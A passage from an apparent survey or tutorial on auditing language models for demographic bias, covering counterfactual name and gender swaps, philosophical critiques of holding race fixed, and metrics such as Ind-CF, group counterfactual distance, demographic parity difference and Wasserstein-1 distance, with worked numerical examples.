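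One precaution is to use many names for each group, matched as closely as possible for age and class. Another is to state facts that a reader might otherwise guess from the name. Leavitt cites an experiment by Butler and Broockman, who wrote to American state legislators under racially distinctive names and stated the writer's party, so that the legislators had less reason to infer it from race. An auditor of loan letters could similarly state the applicant's age and income, though this works only if the reader relies on those facts instead of guessing.

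Leavitt also questions whether the extra signals are always a fault. If people associate a race with certain neighbourhoods or schools, those associations may be part of the effect that a study should measure. Leavitt distinguishes two ways of averaging. Let $y(z,v)$ be the average score of the texts for someone with attribute $z$ and other features $v$. The all-else-equal effect compares the groups at the same features and applies one set of weights $\rho(v)$ to both:

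$$\text{AEE} = \sum_v \left[y(a,v) - y(b,v)\right]\rho(v)$$

The all-else-within-race effect gives each group its own mix of features, $q_a$ or $q_b$:

$$\text{AEWR} = \sum_v y(a,v)\,q_a(v) - \sum_v y(b,v)\,q_b(v)$$

Suppose a lender's letters score 8 for warmth when the applicant lives in a wealthy district and 5 otherwise, regardless of the applicant's group. The all-else-equal effect is then 0. If 80% of group *a* and 30% of group *b* live in wealthy districts, their average scores are 7.4 and 5.9, so the within-race effect is 1.5. The within-race effect equals the demographic parity difference if $v$ covers everything the model receives and the weights match the real population.

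The choice of which features to hold fixed can change a finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. The effect was indistinguishable from zero with all else held equal, but the within-race effect, which lets other features vary with race, showed a preference. It is also possible to hold only some features fixed. A study of police violence could hold fixed whether a civilian openly carries a weapon, which may justify force, but let dress and neighbourhood, which do not, vary with race. An auditor of loan letters might likewise hold debt fixed and let the district vary. The choice then depends on which differences justify different treatment, which statistics cannot settle.

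### Wording and templates

Even an edit that signals only one attribute has to express it in particular words. Writing "Patient gender: female" and changing the pronouns throughout the text both indicate that the patient is a woman, but they change different words, and a language model's output may depend on the wording as well as the gender. Yang and colleagues call every such edit a compound treatment because it combines the attribute with its wording. The effect of gender is therefore well defined only if every way of expressing it produces the same result.

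They list three remedies from the literature on causal inference: specify the edit so precisely that its wording no longer matters, express the attribute in several ways and check that the effect is stable, or find conditions under which an average over the wordings is still meaningful. Their method is a version of the third. It compares the effect of the edit with the effect of a paraphrase that leaves the attribute unchanged.

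Another weakness of templates is that they contain phrases people seldom write. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki and colleagues (2024) tested older base models, which had not yet been trained to respond to users, on three sets of template sentences. The models classified the sentiment of sentences that mentioned different groups. They tended to misclassify sentences about White people as negative more often than those about other groups, and often showed a similar pattern for African Americans.

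Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this is a real bias against White people. Much English text online comes from places with a White majority, where writers mention a president's race if the president is Black but rarely write "White president". White is what linguists call the unmarked case, the one that needs no label, so a template that inserts "White" produces unusual text. The same pattern appeared when the researchers prompted models to classify the sentences instead of training them for the task, so the task training did not cause it. They have not tested their explanation directly. Explicit mentions of White people may also be common in hostile discussions of race, which would give the models a real negative association with the label.

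Comparing "Black" with "White" in a template could show no gap because both labels lower the score, even if the model favours White people whose race isn't mentioned. The problem may be smaller in newer models. The difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of false negative labels, averaged over the three datasets, was 0.207 for Llama-2-13B and 0.020 for Llama-3-8B. Researchers can avoid the label by comparing real texts whose writers have stated their race elsewhere, but they then lose the matched pairs.

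### Whether anyone can switch race and keep the rest

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann objects to the whole procedure. On the social constructivist view, which most academics in the field accept, race consists of social relations and meanings that slavery, segregation and immigration law built up over centuries. These also shape how people interpret someone's other characteristics, so one could not replace a person's race and leave the person otherwise unchanged. If two arrest files, one for a Black arrestee and one for a White arrestee, both list an address in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn, the Black arrestee fits a prosecutor's expectations and the White one doesn't. The same address therefore has a different meaning in each file, and holding it fixed does not hold everything else equal. *Counterfactual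 Situation Testing* (2023) sums up the critique in Kohler-Hausmann's own phrase, "fairness given the difference".

In a well-known experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, which Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, employers called back 50% more applicants with White-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such a study can provide evidence of discrimination, but because most people believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the study isolates race. That belief is a moral judgement and not a result of the method.

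The objection also applies to propagated swaps, in which the auditor changes the attribute and recalculates its consequences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The standard causal diagram has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. Researchers who use it assume that each arrow represents a mechanism that could change on its own, an assumption they call modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails, because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If they are right, an auditor has no neutral way to separate the attribute from its consequences.

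Greiner and Rubin defend counterfactual tests by proposing that they change the decision-maker's perception of race rather than anyone's race. This suits language models, since an auditor can give the same model two versions of a file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer that perceiving someone's race often includes perceiving other things relevant to the decision, so their effects can't be separated. They still think tests of discrimination are possible if researchers state what they take race to be and what treatment would be fair given that. Sen and Wasow defend the tests differently, treating race as a bundle of components, such as name, neighbourhood and dialect, and studying one at a time. Leavitt replies that both sides wrongly assume a causal effect must hold all else equal, and proposes the within-race effect, which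 does not.

Mossé and colleagues accept that nobody can change race without changing the features that constitute it, but deny that this rules out causal claims about race. They compare race to colour. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is red, even though nobody can turn the object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade. Race is similarly a higher-level description of features such as names, schools and appearance, and researchers have to state which features they count as part of it. An auditor who changes "Jamal" to another name but leaves Howard University, a historically Black institution, on the CV is counting the name as part of race but not the university.

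Mossé and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the comparison with colour. The bird reacts the same way to every shade of red, but a reader may react differently to a name than to a university. They therefore allow an approximate version, which requires the average effect of the changes to be close to the effect of almost every one of them. An auditor can easily check this with a language model by trying dozens of cues on the same application. If changing the name and changing the university have very different effects on the letter, no single number describes the effect of race on it.

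## Individual counterfactual distance: one person, two versions

An auditor can use a counterfactual pair and a scorer to measure how much the protected attribute changes the text that one person receives. The individual counterfactual distance is the average size of that change across many people. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the average score of each version, while Huang and colleagues compared the whole distributions of scores.

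### Comparing average scores

Wang and colleagues call their measure Ind-CF:

$$\text{Ind-CF} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{D}} \Big|\,\mathbb{E}[Q(Y_{A\leftarrow a})\mid u,i] - \mathbb{E}[Q(Y_{A\leftarrow a'})\mid u,i]\,\Big|$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of test cases, each consisting of a user $u$ and a recommended item $i$. Each expectation is the average score of all the explanations the model might write for that user and item, the first with the attribute set to $a$ and the second with it set to $a'$. Wang and colleagues estimated each average from three generated explanations.

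Suppose an auditor of a film site takes three users, generates three explanations for each version of each user, and counts the features each explanation mentions.

| User | Features, as a woman | Features, as a man | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 3, 4 (average 3) | 5, 5, 5 (average 5) | 2 |
| Ben | 2, 3, 4 (average 3) | 4, 5, 6 (average 5) | 2 |
| Cleo | 3, 3, 3 (average 3) | 2, 3, 4 (average 3) | 0 |

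Ind-CF is (2 + 2 + 0) / 3, or about 1.33 features. The auditor averages over texts before taking the absolute value, so random variation between texts partly cancels out. With only three texts per version, much of this variation remains and tends to push the measure up.

### What the averages miss

Cleo contributes nothing to Ind-CF, although her explanations vary more when the model treats her as a man. The Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average movement that turns one distribution of scores into another, does register this. When both versions have the same number of scores, the auditor sorts each list, pairs the lowest score with the lowest, the next with the next and so on, and averages the absolute differences:

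$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |s_{(k)} - t_{(k)}|$$

For Cleo, the pairs are 3 and 2, 3 and 3, and 3 and 4, so the distance is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. For Ana, it is (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2, which equals the difference of averages because every pair differs in the same direction. The Wasserstein-1 distance is never smaller than the difference of averages, and it is larger whenever some pairs differ in opposite directions.

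The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a model writes reference letters, and a sentiment scorer rates them from 0 to 1. When an applicant is described as a man, the letter is always lukewarm and scores 0.5. When the same applicant is described as a woman, half the letters are glowing and score 1, and the other half are damning and score 0. Both averages are 0.5, so the difference of averages is 0. But turning one distribution into the other means moving every score by 0.5, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.5.

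A simple scorer could easily produce this pattern. The word-list scorer that Huang and colleagues used gives a sentence 0.5 if it has no opinion words, 1 if all its opinion words are positive, and 0 if all are negative. A model that writes neutral sentences about one group and mixes praise with insults for another could produce these scores.

In an example from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), men's and women's ratings of an online comment had the same mean, 0.375, but different distributions. The study therefore compares a language-model judge with each group's full distribution of ratings. On a scale with $K$ points, the largest possible distance is $K-1$, and dividing by $K-1$ makes results from different scales comparable.

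Wang and colleagues' definition of fairness requires the two versions' scores to have the same distribution. Their measure compares only the averages. They acknowledged this limitation and suggested that later work could match other features of the distributions. An Ind-CF of zero is therefore necessary but not sufficient for fairness under their definition.

### The link to demographic parity

Huang and colleagues chose the Wasserstein-1 distance because of its connection to demographic parity. Turning a score into a yes-or-no outcome requires a threshold $\tau$. A letter might count as favourable if it scores above 0.6, for instance. The demographic disparity is then the gap between the two versions' shares of favourable letters, but it depends on the threshold, which is often arbitrary. For scores between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein-1 distance equals this gap averaged over all possible thresholds:

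$$W_1(P_S, P_T) = \int_0^1 \big|P(S>\tau) - P(T>\tau)\big|\,d\tau$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the scores of the two versions. The reason is easiest to see with ten letters per version.

1. Take one pair of scores, such as 0.3 and 0.7. A threshold chosen at random falls between them 40% of the time, which is also the distance between them. The distance between any two scores is therefore the share of thresholds that separate them, putting one above and the other below.
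2. The Wasserstein-1 distance averages these distances over the sorted pairs. It therefore equals the share of pairs that a threshold separates, averaged over all thresholds.
3. Now fix one threshold, and suppose six letters of the first version and four of the second score above it. Because both lists are sorted, these are the top six and the top four. The threshold separates only the fifth and sixth pairs from the top, which is 20% of the pairs. The gap between the favourable rates, 60% and 40%, is also 20 percentage points.

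The share of separated pairs equals the gap in rates at every threshold, so the averages are equal too. No other pairing of the letters could give a smaller distance, because with six letters above the threshold on one side and four on the other, at least two pairs must be separated.

In *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019), Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues proved the result for continuous distributions. They also showed that the distance equals the expected share of decisions that would change, at a random threshold, if one group's scores were moved onto the other's with the least total movement. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the favourable rates match at every threshold. They call this condition strong demographic parity, and it is stricter than requiring equal averages.

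The difference of averages has a similar formula, but without the absolute value inside the integral:

$$\mathbb{E}[S] - \mathbb{E}[T] = \int_0^1 \big(P(S>\tau) - P(T>\tau)\big)\,d\tau$$

Gaps at different thresholds can therefore cancel. In the reference letter example, an employer who accepts any letter scoring above 0.3 accepts all the lukewarm letters and half of the variable ones. An employer who requires more than 0.7 accepts none of the lukewarm letters and half of the variable ones. The gap is 50 percentage points at both thresholds, but it favours the male version at the lower one and the female version at the higher one. Neither version is better for every purpose, and the distance of 0.5 shows only that they differ.

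If a scorer uses a different range, its scores have to be rescaled before the threshold interpretation applies. For example, if feature coverage runs from 0 to 10, a distance of 2 features corresponds to an average gap of 20 percentage points.

### The sentiment experiment

Huang and colleagues applied the distance to text that language models generated about countries, occupations and people's names. For each of these attributes they wrote ten templates, such as "People from ___ are" and "You are a/an ___, and you". They filled the gap with one of 10 countries, 29 occupations or 34 names, had a model generate 1,000 continuations of each prompt and scored their sentiment. The measure, which they call average individual fairness (I.F.) even though a higher value means less fairness, is

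$$\text{I.F.} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j<k} W_1(P_{m,j},\,P_{m,k})$$

In the formula, $M$ is the number of templates, $N$ is the number of pairs of attribute values, and $P_{m,j}$ is the distribution of sentiment scores for template $m$ filled with the $j$-th value. The inner sum covers every pair once, and dividing by $MN$ gives the average. With 29 occupations there are 406 pairs, so the result for occupations averages 4,060 distances calculated from 290,000 sentences. The "individual" here is a sentence opening, not a person. Huang and colleagues also defined a group version, which compares each group's scores with everyone's.

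For scale, the distance between GPT-2's continuations about the baker and those about the accountant was 0.13, which means that at a random threshold, the share of positive continuations differed by an average of 13 percentage points.

Averaging over all pairs can make the mistreatment of one group look small. If a model writes harshly about one of ten countries, with a distance of 0.5 between it and each of the others, and treats the other nine identically, only 9 of the 45 pairs differ and the average distance is 0.1. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) describes an alternative that compares each group with a background, such as a privileged group, all the examples or the unedited text. Huang and colleagues' formal definition of fairness is stricter than their average because it requires every pair's distance to be below a chosen limit.

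The choice of countries also affects the results. Huang and colleagues first ran a long list of countries through their model and kept those with the most positive or negative continuations, including Syria, Libya, Denmark and Iceland. The distances for countries therefore describe extreme rather than typical cases.

The study used three sentiment scorers because any one of them may be biased: Google's commercial sentiment service, a classifier based on the language model BERT, and the word-list scorer. The word-list scorer was the least accurate on a standard test, at 69.6% against 92.7% for the BERT classifier, but its score depends only on opinion words, so it has no learned associations with countries or jobs. On 100 generated sentences, the scores had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.75 for Google's service, 0.79 for BERT and 0.67 for the word list. The human raters agreed with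 each other only moderately (kappa 0.47). These overall correlations do not show whether the scorers are equally accurate for every country or occupation.

### Reducing the distance

Huang and colleagues then tried to reduce the distance in two models of their own, one trained on Wikipedia and one on news articles. They worked with each model's hidden features, the internal numbers from which it predicts the next words. Penalising the Wasserstein-1 distance directly would have taken too much computation, because it required generating many continuations at every training step.

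Both of their methods take a passage up to a sensitive word such as "designer", replace that word with another such as "accountant", and add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{fairness}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ measures how badly the model predicts real text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Embedding regularisation penalises any difference between the hidden features of the two versions. Sentiment regularisation passes the features through a small sentiment classifier and penalises only differences in the classifier's internal values or its output. In principle, the model can still write about design for the designer and tax for the accountant, as long as the sentiment is similar.

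Both methods reduced the distance, and a stronger penalty generally reduced it further. This held for all three scorers. Human raters also scored 50 continuations each of "You are a designer, and you" and "You are an accountant, and you". The distance calculated from their ratings fell from 0.333 in the original model to 0.056 after sentiment regularisation. For "Libya is" and "Iceland is" it fell from 0.291 to 0.155. The human check covered only these two pairs, with few sentences for each prompt.

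The continuations also became less relevant. Huang and colleagues used a separate language model to count the continuations that were close in meaning to the prompt, and also counted those that mentioned the occupation. The table gives the results for the news model, along with its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts real text.

| Method and strength | Close to the prompt | Mention the occupation | Perplexity |
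|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 17.9% | 9.9% | 17.9 |
| Embedding, λ = 1 | 12.8% | 5.6% | 17.6 |
| Embedding, λ = 10 | 7.3% | 2.2% | 17.8 |
| Embedding, λ = 100 | 5.9% | 1.8% | 18.5 |
| Sentiment, λ = 10 | 14.5% | 6.4% | 17.6 |
| Sentiment, λ = 100 | 10.8% | 4.5% | 17.7 |
| Sentiment, λ = 1000 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 17.9 |

Perplexity barely changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed the loss of relevance. Sentiment regularisation was the better method because it kept more relevance at a similar counterfactual distance.

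With embedding regularisation at λ = 1000, the occupation in the prompt had almost no effect on the model's text. Given the same random seed, the model continued "I got a new job as a sheriff" and the same prompt with "designer" in nearly the same words, about "a hiring and replication at the SureStart", which had nothing to do with either job. A model whose output doesn't depend on the attribute has a distance of zero however bad its text is, so a low distance means little without a separate measure of quality.

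Demir and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a newer model, Qwen3-4B. They first trained it on conversations that never mentioned people. The resulting model responded similarly to both versions of a prompt but was unhelpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model made it more helpful but also increased the differences between groups.

One of their remedies applies the idea behind Ind-CF during training, with the reward model as the scorer. It generates several replies to each version of a prompt, compares the average rewards $\mu$ and $\mu'$, and adds the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu-\mu')^2$. After this training, some replies still differed in substance or brought up identity for only one of the groups. Equal averages don't rule this out, since two different replies may earn the same reward.

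The reward model was also biased, giving the same reply a higher reward when the prompt described a white or male person. In an improved version of the remedy, Demir and colleagues swapped the demographic words in one set of replies and scored both sets under the same prompt, so that a constant preference for one prompt would cancel out. Judge models rated this version's replies the most even-handed of all the methods tested. None of the remedies completely prevented reinforcement learning from increasing bias.

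### Strict and weak sentiment parity

Bouchard offers two simpler variants for companies that want to test their own prompts. Strict counterfactual sentiment parity pools the scores of all replies for each group and calculates the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions. Weak counterfactual sentiment parity compares the shares of each group's replies that score above a single threshold, which makes it a demographic parity difference calculated on matched prompts.

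Bouchard credits the strict version to Huang and colleagues. They calculated a distance for each template and then averaged the distances, but Bouchard's formula pools the scores first. Pooling is practical when there are many prompts and only one or two replies to each, too few to estimate a distribution for every prompt. But it lets opposite effects cancel out. If a model writes warmer letters for women who apply for nursing jobs and for men who apply for engineering jobs, the pooled distributions may be identical.

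The table compares the measures on four invented cases, with a threshold of 0.5 for weak parity.

| Scores for the two versions | Difference of averages, per prompt | Wasserstein-1, per prompt | Strict parity | Weak parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5; 0 or 1 equally often | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 on one prompt, 0.4 and 0.8 on another | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
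| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Weak parity counts a trivial difference as the largest possible gap if the scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and counts a large difference as zero if they fall on the same side. It makes sense when the threshold has a real consequence, for example if a company sends only letters that score above 0.5.

Individual replies can also differ greatly when the overall value is low. CVS Health's *Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, a demonstration of Bouchard's software toolkit LangFair, uses 246 prompts that mention race. A language model answered white, black, Asian and Hispanic versions of each prompt once. Strict parity ranged from 0.005 to 0.012 across the six pairs of groups. Yet in one case the sentiment scores of the Asian and Hispanic versions differed by 0.655, because one continuation was "media limited?" and the other "media accurate?".

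With one reply per version, such a difference could be chance. Averaging the absolute differences would not have revealed it either, because one difference of 0.655 adds less than 0.003 to an average over 246 prompts. An auditor therefore needs to check the largest individual differences as well as the overall value, and to generate more replies for the prompts that produced them. Bouchard examined individual scores in tests of two older models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 25 replies to each prompt, and found many pairs of replies with large differences in sentiment.

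### Harm in both directions

Like the unfairness score for decisions, Ind-CF takes the absolute value for each person, so one person's loss cannot cancel another's gain. In the film example, Ana and Ben both get two more features as a man. Suppose Ben's scores were swapped, giving him five features as a woman and three as a man. The average signed difference, the man's score minus the woman's, would fall from 1.33 to 0. Ind-CF would stay at 1.33, because the model would still be giving both users different explanations because of their gender.

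However, Ind-CF has the same value in the two cases, so an auditor cannot tell from it whether the model favours men or favours neither gender overall. The Wasserstein-1 distance has the same limitation, because it does not depend on which version comes first. If an Ind-CF of 1.33 is larger than chance would produce, the auditor knows that gender changes the text, but not who is worse off.

Signed differences show which identity received the higher score, which distances do not. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports them for career advice from GPT-4 and a LLaMA model, subtracting the score for one identity from the score for another on the same prompt and averaging over prompts. For GPT-4, the differences in sentiment were moderate but not statistically significant, while some differences in hedging (cautious wording) were significant. Identity may still have an effect when the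 average signed difference is not significant, because differences that favour one group on some prompts can cancel out differences that favour the other group on the rest.

If Ind-CF is about as large as the absolute value of the average signed difference, nearly all the differences have the same sign and one group is consistently worse off. If Ind-CF is much larger, either the attribute affects different people in opposite directions or much of the measured distance is random variation between texts.

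## Group counterfactual distance and demographic parity difference

Ind-CF averages the size of each person's score change, so it cannot show whether a group as a whole would receive better or worse texts. The group counterfactual distance (Grp-CF) switches the attribute of everyone in a group and measures the change in the group's average score. The demographic parity difference (DPD) compares the groups' average scores without switching any attributes.

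### The formulas

Let $q_a(u,i)$ be the average score of the explanations a model writes for user $u$ and item $i$ when the attribute is set to $a$. Wang and colleagues define the group counterfactual distance as

$$\text{Grp-CF} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)}\sum_{a}\sum_{a'\neq a}\left|\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_a|}\sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{D}_a}\big(q_a(u,i)-q_{a'}(u,i)\big)\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attribute values and $\mathcal{D}_a$ contains the test cases of users whose real value is $a$. An auditor of a film site would average the men's scores with their gender given as male, average them again with it given as female, and take the absolute difference between the two averages. The auditor would then do the same for the women and average the two differences. Ind-CF takes the absolute value for each person, whereas Grp-CF takes it only after averaging over the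 group.

*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* criticizes pairwise counterfactual definitions for ignoring random variation between replies. This variation affects Grp-CF less than Ind-CF because averaging over a whole group cancels out much of it.

The demographic parity difference for text scores is the average absolute gap over all pairs of groups:

$$\text{DPD} = \frac{2}{|\mathcal{A}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)}\sum_{\{a,a'\}}\left|\bar{q}_a-\bar{q}_{a'}\right|$$

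where $\bar{q}_a$ is the average of $q_a(u,i)$ over the test cases in $\mathcal{D}_a$. Wang and colleagues call this measure demographic disparity and abbreviate it DDP.

Huang and colleagues compare each group with everyone instead of comparing groups in pairs. Their group metric, average group fairness (G.F.), is

$$\text{G.F.} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a} W_1(P_S^{a},\,P_S^{*})$$

where $P_S^{a}$ is the distribution of sentiment scores for texts about group $a$ and $P_S^{*}$ is the distribution for all the texts pooled together. As with their individual metric, a higher value means less fairness.

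With two groups, G.F. is always half the Wasserstein-1 distance between them. Suppose texts about women make up a share $w$ of the pool, and the distance between the men's and women's scores is $d$. The men's scores are then $wd$ from the pool, and the women's scores are $(1-w)d$ from it. These distances add up to $d$, so their average is $d/2$. A G.F. of 0.05 for male and female names therefore means that the two distributions are 0.10 apart.

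The separate distances are harder to interpret when group sizes differ. If 90% of the texts are about men, the pool mostly reflects the men's scores, so the women's scores are nine times as far from it as the men's. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* describes metrics that avoid this by comparing each group with everyone outside it.

### Scale and quality

A gap between two approval rates lies between 0 and 1, but a gap between two counts has no fixed scale. A DPD of one feature is large if explanations mention two features on average and small if they mention twenty. An auditor therefore needs to report the group averages as well as the gap.

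Dividing one average by the other removes the unit, but *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* warns that ratios exaggerate differences between low scores and understate differences between high ones. If one group's explanations mention 0.2 features on average and another's mention 0.1, the ratio is 2, although the difference is one feature in every ten explanations.

A small gap can also come from texts that are equally bad for everyone. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which measures gaps in the quality of text about images, therefore combines quality and fairness in one number:

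$$\text{ES-}M = \frac{M_{\text{all}}}{1+\Delta M}$$

$M_{\text{all}}$ is the average score over the groups and $\Delta M$ is the gap between their scores. The result depends on the unit of the score. A system with an average of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2 gets 0.67, which ranks it above a system with an average of 0.6 and no gap, which gets 0.6. If the same scores are written as percentages, the first system gets 80/21, or about 3.8, and the second gets 60, so the ranking reverses. Showing the average and the gap separately avoids this.

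### Three worked cases

Each of the following cases involves two men and two women, with one explanation score per version. The scorer counts the features an explanation mentions.

| Case | Men, as men | Men, as women | Women, as women | Women, as men | Ind-CF | Grp-CF | DPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite effects | 6, 4 | 4, 6 | 5, 3 | 7, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No effect | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
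| Hidden effect | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When the effects are opposite, switching gender changes each person's explanation by two features. One man and one woman lose two, while the other man and woman gain two, so the average stays at 5 for men and 4 for women. Grp-CF is therefore 0, although the model treats all four people differently because of their gender.

In the no-effect case, gender does not change the model's output, but the men still average one more feature. This gap must come from something else that differs between the groups, such as the users' earlier reviews or the items the site recommended to them.

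In the hidden-effect case, everyone receives five features, so comparing the groups shows no difference. But both the men and the women would get two more features if presented to the model as men rather than as women. The women's histories or items lead to two more features than the men's, which offsets the effect of gender.

The gap between two groups can be split into the effect of the attribute and the effect of everything else. In the formula, a bar denotes an average over the people named in the subscript, and the superscript shows how the model treats them:

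$$\bar{q}_{\text{men}}^{\,m}-\bar{q}_{\text{women}}^{\,w} = \left(\bar{q}_{\text{men}}^{\,m}-\bar{q}_{\text{men}}^{\,w}\right)+\left(\bar{q}_{\text{men}}^{\,w}-\bar{q}_{\text{women}}^{\,w}\right)$$

The first bracket is the change when the auditor switches the men to women. The second is the gap that remains when the model treats everyone as a woman, which reflects differences in history and items. For the hidden effect, the two parts are 2 and −2. In the other two cases they are 0 and 1. An auditor could also treat everyone as a man, which may give a different split if switching affects men and women by different amounts.

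If both groups have the same histories and items, the second bracket is zero, so with two groups DPD equals Grp-CF. This condition holds in template tests such as Huang's, where every group appears in the same sentences, but rarely for a shop's real users.

### When the mix of items reverses a gap

Differences in the items each group receives can even reverse the direction of a gap. Suppose a shop's explanations mention more features for consoles than for cables, and one more feature for women than for men on either product. Men's explanations can still mention more features on average if men are shown consoles more often than women are.

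| | Features for a console | Features for a cable | Share of recommendations that are consoles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 | 3 | 80% | 7 |
| Women | 9 | 4 | 40% | 6 |

Women get a more detailed explanation than men for every product, but men's explanations are more detailed on average because the shop recommends more consoles to men. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every category disappears or reverses in the total. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) points out that demographic parity is vulnerable to this paradox in the graduate admissions example discussed earlier, where the gap between men and women disappeared within departments.

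The overall gap still describes a difference in what the two groups receive. If the shop has no good reason to recommend cables to women, women can fairly object to getting less detailed explanations on average, but the problem is in the recommendations rather than in how the explanations are written. Comparing men and women within each product as well as overall shows whether the gap comes from the recommendations, the writing, or both.

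### What a zero on one measure implies

If Ind-CF is zero, no one's average score changes, so no group's average changes and Grp-CF is zero too. This is the only case where a zero on one of the three metrics guarantees a zero on another. With opposite effects, Grp-CF is zero but Ind-CF and DPD are not. With no effect, Ind-CF and Grp-CF are zero but DPD is not. With the hidden effect, DPD is zero but the other two are not.

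All three can be zero while the texts still differ, as in the earlier example of lukewarm and variable reference letters with the same average score. G.F. would be 0.25 in that example because it compares whole distributions. It can still miss effects that cancel out when an auditor pools scores from different prompts.

### When Grp-CF can exceed Ind-CF

Within a single group, the absolute value of the average change cannot be larger than the average absolute change, and it is smaller whenever some changes are positive and others negative. Across several groups, however, Grp-CF can exceed Ind-CF, because the published formulas give every test case equal weight in Ind-CF but every group equal weight in Grp-CF.

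Suppose an auditor tests 90 men and 10 women, with one item each. Switching gender doesn't change the men's explanations but adds two features to each woman's explanation.

- Ind-CF is (90 × 0 + 10 × 2) / 100 = 0.2.
- Grp-CF is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1.

If the groups have equal numbers of test cases, Grp-CF cannot exceed Ind-CF. The same holds for groups of any size if the auditor computes Ind-CF within each group and then averages the groups equally. With the published weighting, the limit is

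$$\text{Grp-CF} \le \frac{\text{Ind-CF}}{|\mathcal{A}|\,p_{\min}}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share of the test cases. In the example this gives 0.2 / (2 × 0.1) = 1, which is exactly the value that Grp-CF reaches.

With three or more attribute values, these limits also hold only if both measures average over the same alternative values. Wang and colleagues' formula for Ind-CF uses only one alternative value, so an auditor with three groups must decide whether to try both other values.

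### Whether parity and counterfactual fairness coincide

In the case of no effect, switching gender changes nothing, yet the groups' averages differ. This seems to conflict with Rosenblatt's claim that counterfactual fairness ensures demographic parity. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) accepts the implication only if the background factors are independent of the attribute, as mentioned earlier. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves a similar result for admissions, assuming that no hidden factor influences both sex and the other variables.

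These results don't apply to a gender switch that leaves the user's history fixed. If gender helped shape the history, a full counterfactual would change the history too, which might change the scores. If the histories differ for some other reason, the background factors are not independent of gender, so the proof's condition fails.

Silva answers Rosenblatt's converse claim, that demographic parity all but ensures counterfactual fairness, with a counterexample. Suppose a lender scores each applicant by how far their income $X$ lies from their own group's average, measured in standard deviations:

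$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X-\mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

If incomes follow a normal distribution in both groups, the scores do too, with the same average and spread in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Counterfactual fairness also requires that each applicant would have had the same relative position in the other group. Whether this is true depends on the correlation $\rho$ between a person's real and counterfactual incomes.

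If $\rho$ is 1, relative positions stay the same and the lender is counterfactually fair. If $\rho$ is 0.5, people one standard deviation above their own group's average would on average be half a standard deviation above the other group's average, with wide variation between individuals. Nobody can observe both incomes of one person, so nobody can determine $\rho$ from records or experiments.

Silva argues that Rosenblatt's proof constructs a variable from the predictions and then treats it as a real background cause. The two kinds of fairness can coincide only under strong causal assumptions. Rosenblatt's experiments led to a more modest proposal, that fair algorithms should preserve the order of individuals within each group, as the lender in this example does.

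Counterfactuals are easier to observe when an auditor edits the input of a text generator. The auditor can run both versions for every user and score both texts to see how the model responds to the edit. However, if the auditor also wants to change the user's history, the auditor cannot observe what that history would have been.

### Score parity

Some texts ought to differ between groups. A biography normally uses "she" for a woman and "he" for a man, so a scorer that counts female pronouns would find a large gap between the two groups even if every biography were correct.

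Sicilia and Alikhani (2023), in *Learning to Generate Equitable Text in Dialogue from Biased Training Data*, propose a definition that covers such cases. Let $A$ be 1 if the context of a dialogue $D$ involves the protected attribute, such as a conversation about a female scientist, and 0 if it doesn't. Score parity holds if

$$\mathbb{E}[s(D,0)\mid A=0] = \mathbb{E}[s(D,1)\mid A=1]$$

The scoring function $s$ returns a value between 0 and 1 and may depend on the attribute as well as the text. The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides.

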